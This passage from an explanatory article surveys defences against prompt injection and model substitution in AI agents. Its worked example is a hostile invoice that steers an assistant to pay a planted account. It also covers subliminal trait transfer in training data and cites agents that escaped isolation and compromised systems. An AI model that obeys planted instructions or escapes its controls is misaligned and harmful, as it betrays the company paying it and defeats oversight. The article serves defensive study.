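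A fingerprint is probabilistic evidence, and Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model supports a finding of substitution without proving it. The three services were popular ones in an unusually opaque market. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so we can infer little about established hosts from a failure rate near half. Passing the fingerprint test is also weak evidence, because a service can change models the next day.

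It is harder to catch a host that substitutes only some of the time. Honest hosts also serve the same model in different ways. They choose different settings for randomness, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, and each choice changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for this. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights and proceeds in four steps:

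1. Send the service a few hundred prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the claimed model locally and measure how surprising it finds each answer. A token's surprisal is s = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With H for the expected surprisal at each position and σ² for its variance, the score for a whole answer is z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²). Text that the claimed model really wrote should score near zero.
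3. Choose the single randomness setting, or temperature, that brings the scores across the whole batch as close as possible to a total of zero. Most honest differences in settings shift the batch together, so this step removes much of their effect.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest configurations of the model normally produce, flag the service.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 ordinary endpoints that the study treated as honest. The study simulated cheating by replacing some answers with answers from other models. When one answer in ten was replaced across 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and each audit cost under $0.16 in API charges. Two older tests, calibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutions.

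The new test rarely detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. The detection rate was 0% when the substitute supplied one answer in ten and only 7% when it supplied one in four. The test also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

An agent's choice of tools can also help identify the model behind it. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hosts' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, so it compares which tools a model chooses in a set of standard situations. With a trusted copy of the model for reference, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation. Tool choice is also closer to the behaviour that matters to a company whose assistant mostly calls tools.

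A host can defeat all these methods if it recognises an audit, by answering the auditor with the real model and everybody else with the cheap one. To prevent this, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* proposes that the host commit to a 224-byte summary of the model's internal activity when it gives each answer, so that it cannot produce one later just for the auditor. The reported overhead is at most 2.1%. A customer cannot impose this on a host, so for now it is mostly something to ask for in a contract. A signature on the output would identify the service that sent it, but would not show which model ran.

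### When the output becomes training data

So far, keeping the model in-house has been a modest reason to trust its output more, but it can be a reason to trust the output less when it goes into a training set.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The team also trained students on numbers from a teacher they had made misaligned. Those students sometimes gave violent or destructive answers to ordinary questions, even though the team had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher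 and student came from different base models.

A little algebra shows why a shared base matters. Let both models start from weights θ, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance to θ + δ. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J is a matrix recording how much each part of the output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With the usual squared-error measure, that step is proportional to JᵀJδ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

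δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and the step can move the student closer to the teacher or further away. The algebra covers only one small step, so the evidence about real fine-tuning comes from the experiments.

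Suppose the company keeps the assistant's database rows, output (d), and a year later uses them to fine-tune the next version of the same model. Even if a reviewer confirms that every row is accurate and harmless, the rows could still pass on a flaw that isn't visible in any of them. The company has reason to be cautious here because its own model wrote the rows, so the model that wrote them and the model being trained share a base. Rows written by a model with a different base would carry less of this risk, but Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output can spread its biases, pass on proprietary data it absorbed, and add a second layer of unknown sources. In either case, whoever assembles the training set needs to know which model wrote each row and which base model it came from, and a bare T records neither.

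### Adding the supplier to the label

Costa and colleagues' richer label, the set of everyone who could have written the data, has room for the missing term. If C is the context, M the model and y the output, the label becomes

writers(y) = writers(C) ∪ suppliers(M),

where suppliers(M) contains whoever could have altered the model. For an in-house model that is the company's own model team. For a hosted model it is the developer and the host, if they are different companies. For downloaded weights run locally, it is the developer and the staff who run them.

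The invoice shows what this changes. Assume that the hosted model comes from one supplier that both trains and serves it.

| What the assistant read and returned | Writers with an in-house model | Writers with a third-party hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice and purchase order; returns $1,840 and 7731 | purchasing staff, outside sender, model team | purchasing staff, outside sender, supplier |
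| Purchase order and vendor record only; returns $1,840 and 4402 | purchasing staff, finance staff, model team | purchasing staff, finance staff, supplier |

If the payment call accepts data only from purchasing staff, finance staff and the model team, it blocks both outputs in the first row because an outsider is among the writers. Training the model in-house therefore doesn't protect against a hostile invoice. In the second row, the in-house output passes, but the hosted output passes only if the company has decided to accept the supplier as a writer at that sink. When the company's labels had no term for the model, it accepted the supplier without noticing.

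A company might reasonably decide that only finance staff may influence an account number. Even the in-house model's output then fails, because its label includes the model team. Taking 4402 straight from the vendor record avoids the problem, because the number's label then includes no model supplier.

Taken literally, the supplier set would include anyone who can publish 250 web pages, because they might have influenced a model trained on the web. A set that broad would make every output U. Naming the supplier is therefore a judgement about who is responsible for the model. The company holds the supplier responsible for filtering its data and guarding its weights, much as it treats a purchase order as the work of purchasing staff without asking whose emails they had read. Somebody should make this judgement explicitly for each supplier and sink, and revisit it when the model or host changes.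 For a shadow service with an anonymous operator and an undocumented route, nobody takes responsibility for the model, so the supplier should be recorded as "anyone".

### Whether to treat all models alike

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and two security groups, argues for treating every model as an untrusted component, without assuming or ruling out a backdoor. Safety has to come from a separate program that checks each action against a policy before allowing it, much as an operating system checks what an application may do. A well-behaved model makes the policy easier to enforce, but the security argument must not depend on the model behaving well.

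There are good reasons for this. Nobody can currently show that a model has no backdoor, not even the company that trained it. Companies also change models often, and a defence that works with any model does not need a new analysis each time. Owning a model does not guarantee control over it either. The paper cites an incident in which agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

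Suppliers do differ, however. An anonymous reseller has far more opportunity and motive to swap a model than a company's own engineers do, and a company that holds the logs can investigate a bad payment properly. Labelling every model untrusted would also require a clerk to approve every payment, which is the main drawback of the "always untrusted" default.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the position paper would still let an untrusted model propose a payment that the policy permits. If the policy can state exactly what a correct payment looks like (an approved purchase order, a matching amount, the account on file), the checking program can enforce it, and the company should apply the same checks at the payment call whoever supplies the model. The supplier matters where nobody can write such a policy. No rule can confirm that a summary left out nothing important,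 that a long program contains no subtle sabotage, or that a training set carries no hidden trait. At those sinks the company would be relying on the model itself, so it needs the supplier's name in the label to decide whether to do so.

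## Labelling an output from everything the model read

Nothing in a model's answer shows which parts of its context shaped it, so the cautious rule counts all of them. If the context holds messages m₁ to mₙ and descriptions of tools t₁ to tₖ, the label of the output y is

ℓ(y) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ) ⊔ ℓ(t₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(tₖ).

The messages include the developer's instructions, the user's request, every tool result and the model's own earlier replies. The formula includes tool descriptions because the model reads them like any other text. If a tool description comes from an outsider whom the company has no reason to rely on, every output is U from the first reply onwards. The formula would also have a term for the model's supplier, but for simplicity this example assumes that the company has accepted its supplier, so that term is T.

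If the inputs are labelled correctly, this rule never labels an output as trusted when untrusted text could have influenced it. However, it also labels as untrusted many outputs that the untrusted text did not affect.

### The FIDES loop on the invoice

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES around this rule. Its *planner* stores the conversation and uses the model to pick the next action. A loop then carries out the action and tracks the labels.

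Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the caterer's invoice, then pay the amount on the purchase order to the account in the vendor record. The simplest planner puts every tool result straight into the conversation. With that planner, the loop runs as follows:

1. **Query the model.** The loop sends the model the conversation and the tool descriptions. So far everything comes from the developer or the clerk, so all of it is T.
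2. **Label the reply.** The reply gets the join of the conversation's label and the tool descriptions' label, T ⊔ T = T. It is a request to read the email.
3. **Check the policy.** The loop compares the labels on the request with what the tool requires. Reading an email does no harm by itself, so the policy permits it in any context.
4. **Call the tool.** The loop fetches the email.
5. **Label the result.** The result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Outsiders can write to the mailbox, so the result is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.

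The planner adds the email to the conversation, which raises the conversation's label to U, and the loop returns to the first step. The model now writes the summary and issues calls to fetch the purchase order and the vendor record. Both come back labelled U, although only staff can edit them, because a result's label includes the label of the call that fetched it. The call's label matters because a hidden line in the invoice could have determined which record was fetched.

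Finally, the model requests a payment of $1,840 to the account ending 4402. Both values are correct and come from company records, but the request is labelled U and the payment call requires T, so the loop blocks it.

### What one email does to the rest of the run

A conversation's label can rise but never fall. If the clerk now asks for a payment to a different supplier, based only on company records, the loop blocks that too. The loop would have allowed the same payment if the clerk had asked for it before the assistant opened the email. The label also spreads through what the assistant writes. A note it saves after reading the invoice is U, and a later session that reads the note becomes U too, if the label was kept after the first session ended.

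This is label creep, and results on AgentDojo give an idea of its size. AgentDojo is a widely used test of agents under prompt injection, with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack). Costa and colleagues ran the simple planner on it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacks. Adding policy checks cut the share of tasks the planner completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. The checks hardly affected the travel results, because the policy let most travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaked.

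If a person can approve blocked actions, the drawback is that they are interrupted. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a label-tracking command shell for agents and compares it with a naive version on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In runs that finished the task, the naive version made 33.40 denied approval requests per task, while the version with finer labels made 2.13.

### Hiding the email behind a variable

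The solution is to keep the untrusted text away from the planner. The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted content and has no tools, so it can only return a value. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them and passes around the names of variables instead of their contents.

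To summarise an email, the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores that as $VAR2. The privileged model then asks the controller to display $VAR2. It completes the task without reading any text that the sender wrote or influenced. Willison allowed one exception, for tasks where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

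Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker who hijacks a summary can still use it to persuade the user to copy private data to the attacker's site.

FIDES adds labels to this pattern and hides less. It puts part of a tool result into a variable only if showing it would raise the conversation's label, so the planner can still read the purchase order in full. It also hides fields individually, so a planner might see the time an email arrived but only a variable name for its body.

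The clerk's request now goes differently:

1. The planner asks for the email. The loop stores the body in a variable, and the conversation stays T.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable, labelled U.
3. The planner reads the purchase order and the vendor record. The requests are T and so are the records, so both results are T.
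4. The planner requests a payment of $1,840 to 4402. The call and its arguments are all T, and the payment goes through.
5. The planner's final reply contains the name of the summary variable, and the loop fills in the text. The clerk's screen accepts U.

### What the quarantined model can and cannot do

The quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email telling it to write an empty summary, and a line in the invoice could also make it report the wrong total. The system limits the harm by restricting where the answer can go. The answer keeps the U label of the text it came from, and the planner never reads it.

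Variables fail when the next step depends on what is inside them. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and a final reply solves it whatever the data is, and *data-dependent* otherwise. "Pay the purchase order to the account on file" is data-independent, while "Pay only if the invoice matches the purchase order" is data-dependent because the planner needs the answer to output (b) before it can choose. It can open the variable, but then the conversation becomes U and the payment call is blocked. FIDES can also restrict the answer to a yes or no and record that restriction in the label, so that a policy can accept the answer on that basis.

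How much this matters depends on the task. By the same paper's count, 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% in both banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want it to do.

### A label for each argument

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the Dual LLM pattern two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But if an attacker has planted a line in the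 notes, the extracted address may be the attacker's, and the document then goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't been hijacked.

The same problem arises with the invoice if the clerk says "pay the account on the invoice". The planner's decision to call the payment tool is trusted because the planner has read nothing untrusted, but the variable it passes to the tool contains 7731.

FIDES can catch this because a variable keeps its label when the loop replaces the name with the contents. Each argument of a call therefore arrives with its own label, beside the label of the call itself:

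| Part of the payment request | Value | Label | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | – | T | T |
| Amount | $1,840, from the purchase order | T | T |
| Account | 7731, from the invoice | U | T |
| Memo line | text from the invoice | U | U |

The account fails the check, so the loop blocks the payment. If the account is instead 4402, taken from the vendor record, the payment goes through, even though the memo line is still in the caterer's words.

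Somebody has to fill in the last column of that table for every tool. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose doing this by each argument's role. Their system, PACT, uses six roles, including targets (recipients, accounts, web addresses), commands, credentials and content. Outside text may fill a content argument but not a target or a command. PACT automatically assigned 87.1% of roles correctly for 20 real tools. It identified the origin of values correctly 77.4% of the time. That is useful for a first draft, but a company would want a person to check the entries for its payment tool.

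Fine-grained requirements also need fine-grained labels on the incoming data. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that tracking fields separately gains nothing if every field inherits its record's label. Someone who knows the data has to specify, for instance, that an outsider can write a transaction's description but not its date.

### CaMeL's plan written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues' own remedy is a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. For "pay the account on the invoice", the program might be:

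```
order   = read_purchase_order("caterer")
invoice = read_email("caterer")
account = quarantined_llm("Find the account number", invoice)
pay(amount=order.amount, account=account)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records what each variable came from, such as `account` from `invoice` and `invoice` from the mailbox. These records, which the paper calls capabilities, can also list who may read a value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that takes the call and its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A payment policy could deny payment to any account that did not come from the vendor record, or refer the case to the clerk.

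CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when it plans. CaMeL's model writes the whole program before any tool has run, so nothing in an email can change it. FIDES chooses one step at a time, reads trusted results as they arrive, and may open a hidden variable if it accepts the higher label. This lets FIDES attempt tasks such as "do what this file says", although the policy will then block most consequential calls. CaMeL is better for privacy because its planning model never receives tool results. A company could therefore use a hosted model to plan and a small local one to read the email.

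CaMeL also has limits. Users have to write and maintain the policies, as the paper acknowledges in a passage Willison quotes. *CaMeLoT* notes that each policy checks one call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a requirement on the whole run, such as "every approved invoice eventually gets paid". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as exceptions make it hard to give firm guarantees about where information flows. If a strange value in an invoice causes an error, for example, that changes which lines run next.

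### When untrusted text chooses the action

Labels on arguments miss what Denning called implicit flows, as one line of a program shows:

`if invoice_matches: pay(1840, 4402)`

Both arguments come from company records, but `invoice_matches` depends on the invoice, so whoever wrote the invoice helps to decide whether the payment happens.

Language designers handle such flows with a *program-counter label*. The program counter records which instruction the computer has reached, and its label is the join of the labels of all the decisions that led there. When the program enters the branch above, the label rises to U, and the interpreter joins U to the label of everything the branch does, including the payment. When the branch ends, the label drops back to what it was.

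In an agent, the label on the tool call serves this purpose. It is the label of the conversation in which the model chose the call, so a planner that has read the invoice can make only U requests, whatever the arguments are. The difference is that a conversation has no point at which a branch ends, so the label can never safely drop. Once the model has read the invoice, every later choice may depend on it.

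Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that permission to make a call should be treated separately from the call's arguments. A coding agent may properly use a log file to identify which file failed a test. But it should not run a database command, retry it or run it twice because of what the log contains, even if the command's name comes from a trusted list. His system therefore checks the origin of each protected field and, separately, the origin of the decision to make the call. In 400 test episodes on code repositories, the agent finished 231 tasks safely and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through.

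FIDES stops short of controlling every such influence. The strong property is *non-interference*. Costa and colleagues discuss it for secrets, so take two versions of the company's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in what is secret. Non-interference requires that the agent, run once on each version, leaves the public data the same both times. FIDES guarantees a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*. Take the sequence of tool calls that the agent made when it started from d₁, and treat that sequence as a fixed function g. Explicit secrecy requires only that

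g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂),

where =ₗ means "agree on all public data". Because g is fixed, the comparison leaves out the agent's choices. If the secret in d₂ would have led the agent to make different calls, explicit secrecy has nothing to say about it. For integrity, read "untrusted" for "secret" and "trusted" for "public".

One of the paper's example runs shows how untrusted data can affect an action while the conversation stays T throughout. The user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Channel names and messages are untrusted, so the planner sees only variable names, which it counts. It picks the channel that returned an empty list and adds Alice. Anyone who could post a message could have changed the count and so the choice of channel. The policy also can't catch attacks that cause inaction. If a planted line persuades a planner not to make a payment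 it should have made, there is no call for the policy to check.

Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because closing them would make the agent nearly useless. For secrets, non-interference would effectively forbid any call that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data. A careless designer can widen the gaps, though. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES to let its planner see yes/no values taken from hidden data, and warned that with unlimited questions the planner could eventually learn everything. The adapted version allows at most five uses of any one variable.

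### Results on AgentDojo, 2025 and 2026

Costa and colleagues' 2025 tests paired every user task with every attack in the same setting. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables help the planner complete tasks while the checks are on. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks, averaged over the four settings.

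| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple planner, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Simple planner, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The paper's summary reports that the extra machinery lowers performance by only 6.3%. That figure compares the two planners with checks off, using o1, the stronger reasoning model. With GPT-4o, the drop is 23.7 points, because GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES needs to compare the simple planner with checks off to FIDES with checks on. In that comparison, performance with o1 falls from 84.0% to 60.8%.

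The perfect security score also depends on choices that favoured the defence. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Their policies also checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that policy, a trusted decision to "pay the account on the invoice" would send the money to account 7731. Requiring the account to be labelled T as well would stop the payment but probably lower the completion rate.

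The comparison with an unchecked agent may be unfair to FIDES in another way. In practice, companies rarely let an agent spend money unsupervised, and a person approves each consequential step. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from the same group at Microsoft, counted how often each design needs that person. These are their results with GPT-5:

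| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planner, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Simple planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by explaining the labels and policies in the planner's instructions and requiring the planner to justify opening a variable before it does so. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document once, instead of requesting many separate approvals. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost rose from 0.4 cents for the simple planner with labels to 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce costs. They also assume that the person approving never approves an attack.

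Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. In May 2026, Fan and colleagues found that, on the three strongest of their five models, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29–31% of tasks, compared with 46–60% for an undefended agent. PACT also stopped every attack and completed 38–46% of tasks.

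Fan and colleagues' security scores deserve less weight than their completion rates. The test had only 27 attack tasks, and on those three models even the undefended agent resisted 89–96% of them, so the gap is one to three attacks. Fan and colleagues also report that some attacks succeeded against FIDES, which is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' finding that none did. They describe FIDES as judging each tool call as a whole, but the original labels every argument, so they may have tested a weaker version.

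Finer labels have not eliminated the drop in task completion. In November 2026, *Flowsh* reported a completion rate of 88.2% on a set of knowledge tasks when a person could approve blocked actions, but only 58.8% when every approval request was refused. On Terminal-Bench the rate fell much less, from 67.8% to 61.8%.

### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft made FIDES available to ordinary developers in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release, which so far supports only Python. Each piece of content carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or user identity). When the framework combines labels, it keeps the most restrictive label of each kind.

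A developer should not rely on the default labels, because descriptions of them conflict. The announcement warned that an unlabelled tool counted as trusted and public, which is dangerous for a tool that reads email. Microsoft's current documentation says such a tool's output is untrusted and public by default. But the same page says that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs. Under that rule, a trusted request to read the mailbox would return a trusted email. Declaring the mail reader's output untrusted takes one line and avoids depending on any of these defaults.

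Two settings on a tool determine what the framework blocks:

- A tool marked as not accepting untrusted content will not run once anything untrusted is in the model's context.
- A tool with a confidentiality limit will not run once the context holds anything above that limit.

Microsoft illustrates the second with an agent that answers bug reports on GitHub. An attacker plants an instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but reading it makes the context private, so the framework then blocks the comment.

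By default, the framework returns an error when it blocks a call, without requesting approval. If a developer turns on approvals, the user sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the problem, and can let the call through. A third mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so a company can see what the rules would block before it enforces them.

The framework also hides untrusted results behind variables by default and supplies a quarantined model to read them. The quarantined model returns placeholder text unless the developer connects an actual model. If the developer turns hiding off, one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation.

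For the invoice assistant, the company would declare the mail reader's output untrusted, set the payment tool to refuse untrusted content, leave hiding on and switch on approvals. The assistant could then pay 4402 from company records by itself, but a request to pay 7731 would go to the clerk. The documented settings apply to a whole tool, so the company couldn't accept the caterer's words in the memo line while refusing the caterer's account number. A payment that quotes the invoice in its memo would therefore go to the clerk too.

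## Narrowing the label to the inputs that mattered

FIDES keeps a conversation trusted by hiding the email from the planner. If the model has already read the email, a company can still ask whether the email affected the output.

Suppose an application loads the caterer's invoice, the purchase order and the vendor record into one context, then asks the model how much the company owes the caterer and which account is on file. The model answers $1,840 and account 4402. Both values come from company records, but the join labels the answer U because the context also included the invoice.

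In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied calls to language models in open-source programs and found that only 12–14% of the values pasted into prompts did not reach the output. But a single untrusted value makes the whole output U, so it can be worth checking whether that value affected the output.

### Answering again without the invoice

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to drop the labels of documents that did not matter. With only two labels, it has four steps:

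1. Run the model on the prompt x and all the documents C, and keep the answer y.
2. Set aside the untrusted documents, which leaves the trusted ones, C_T.
3. Measure how much less likely y becomes when the model has only C_T.
4. If the loss is at most a chosen tolerance λ, run the model again on C_T alone and return the new answer, labelled T. Otherwise the label stays U.

The measure is *perplexity*. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

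PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean the text was more surprising. The test in step 4 is

PPL(y | x, C_T) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ.

Suppose the answer's perplexity is 1.8 with all three documents and 1.9 without the invoice, and λ is 0.2. The loss of 0.1 is below λ, so the program goes on to the second run. If the clerk had instead asked for the account on the invoice, the answer would be 7731, which appears nowhere in the company's records. Removing the invoice might then raise the perplexity from 1.8 to 4.0, a loss of 2.2, and the label would stay U.

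The test can be wrong because perplexity averages over the whole answer, so in a long answer, a large change in one important token barely affects it. Suppose a hidden line in the invoice caused the token 7731 to appear in a 200-token answer. Without the invoice, that token's probability might fall from 0.56 to 0.001 while the others stay the same. The perplexity would then rise only from 1.8 to about 1.86, which easily passes the test.

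The second run keeps this mistake from making the label wrong. The program discards the answer it tested and returns a new one that the model wrote from the purchase order and the vendor record alone, so whoever wrote the invoice had no chance to put 7731 in it. The T label depends only on what the model read, so it is correct even if the estimate was wrong or a document contains a prompt injection. If the model did need the untrusted document, the new answer may be worse.

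The idea resembles secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level.

The guarantee holds only if the input labels are correct and untrusted text did not influence which trusted documents are in the context. If an agent fetched the vendor record after reading the invoice, the invoice may have influenced which record it fetched, and answering again from that record would not undo that influence.

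An outsider can also add distracting text to keep the label from improving, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a degradation-of-service attack. At the payment call, the attack would delay a payment but could not redirect it.

When it is clear from the start that an output must be T, the program can give the model only the trusted documents and skip the test. That is the better design for the payment call. The test is useful when nobody yet knows where an output will go, as with an answer that a program saves for reuse or an email that people may forward.

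### Results with Llama 2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. These models date from 2023, so the results are old. They compared the method with *introspection*, which means asking the model which documents it used.

There were three tests:

- **Personal records.** The documents listed invented people's social security numbers and birth dates, and each document had its own label. Each question came with 14 documents, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The method had to find every smallest combination that was enough to answer.
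- **News.** Each pair of articles on a topic had one reliable article and one fake one. A better label was possible for 647 of the 3,465 questions.
- **Agent conversations.** The team wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. A better label was possible in 20.

In each cell, the figure for the smaller model comes first.

| Test | Measure | Influence method | Introspection | Missed labels, influence method |
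|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Exactly the right set of labels | 85.9% / 85.9% | 1.6% / 12.7% | – |
| News | Label improved where possible | 56.7% / 39.3% | – | 22.7% / 18.6% |
| Agent conversations | Label improved where possible | 85% / 95% | 45% / 80% | 5.6% / 9.5% |

A label is missed when the method drops a document the answer needed. On the news test, this happened in about a fifth of the cases where the method improved a label, and more often when a realistic search step chose the articles. The model answers again after documents are dropped, so these misses damaged answers but didn't create false labels. In the agent test, regenerated answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did when the untrusted document was unnecessary. When the document was necessary, their overlap with the reference fell by 0.31 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

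Introspection improved greatly with model size, and current models may be much better at it. But if a program relabels the original answer based only on the model's report of which documents mattered, any document the model omits can cause the answer to be wrongly labeled T.

The method's accuracy was very sensitive to λ, and the best value was higher for news articles than for personal records. A company would therefore have to tune λ on examples of its own work.

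### Measuring influence inside the model

Two methods from 2026 estimate influence from the model's internal calculations instead of removing documents. The first is Geometric InformationFlow (*GIF*; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026). A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much the probabilities of the next token would change if a little random noise were added to the embeddings of one passage. If the change would be noticeable, the passage has a strong influence on that token.

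The exact quantity is the mutual information between the noise and the next token, meaning how much someone who saw the token would learn about the noise. It is too expensive to compute, so GIF uses an upper bound:

I(noise; next token) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ).

On the right, I is the identity matrix and τ is the noise variance. The matrix M measures how strongly noise in each direction changes the next-token probabilities, and o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. Štorek and colleagues proved the bound and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In their example, a hiring assistant reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction and 27 to the company's hiring criteria.

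The proof covers tiny changes to the embeddings, whereas an attacker replaces whole sentences. When the model is very confident, a passage can decide the output even though tiny changes to the passage would barely affect it. If the model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p, M contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Output (b) is a short, confident answer of this kind, so if the invoice makes the model almost certain that it matches the purchase order, GIF's score for the invoice can be close to zero.

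Xu and colleagues measured the problem by checking how often GIF scored an input that reached the output above one that did not, on the most confident fifth of outputs. The original form of GIF did so 49–65% of the time and a stronger form they built did so 63–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. They used their own implementation of GIF, and their test differs from the use its inventors intended.

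Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF could distinguish hijacked agent runs from clean ones by counting how many of the tokens it ranked as most influential came from the injected text. On AgentDojo, this count was higher for a hijacked run than for a clean one 75% of the time with the top five tokens, and 91% of the time with the top 50. The method worked less well for detecting privacy leaks in web browsing, at 64–75%. In these tests, the injected words were already known. In a real system, another model has to decide whether the influence is harmful, and the proof doesn't cover that decision.

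GIF makes this second model's task easier. With the three most influential passages highlighted, the small model Qwen 3 8B judged runs about as well as GPT-5.5 did from the full record, at less than 1/81 of the cost. GIF can also identify attacks that a benchmark counts as failed. In one run, an agent emailed an attacker's address but with the wrong contents, so the benchmark counted the attack as failed. GIF traced 31% of the influence on the address to the injected text.

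The second method, Sightline, uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which spreads its weight over the earlier tokens. Sightline records how much weight each head places on each input as the model produces the output. A model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then gives each input a score and drops the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

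The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Take n groups of programs for which the right answers are known, and draw one input from each that really did reach the output. Sort their scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a fraction α of real influences, set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean "round down". With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If new programs resemble the old ones, a randomly chosen real influence falls below the threshold at most 1% of the time on average.

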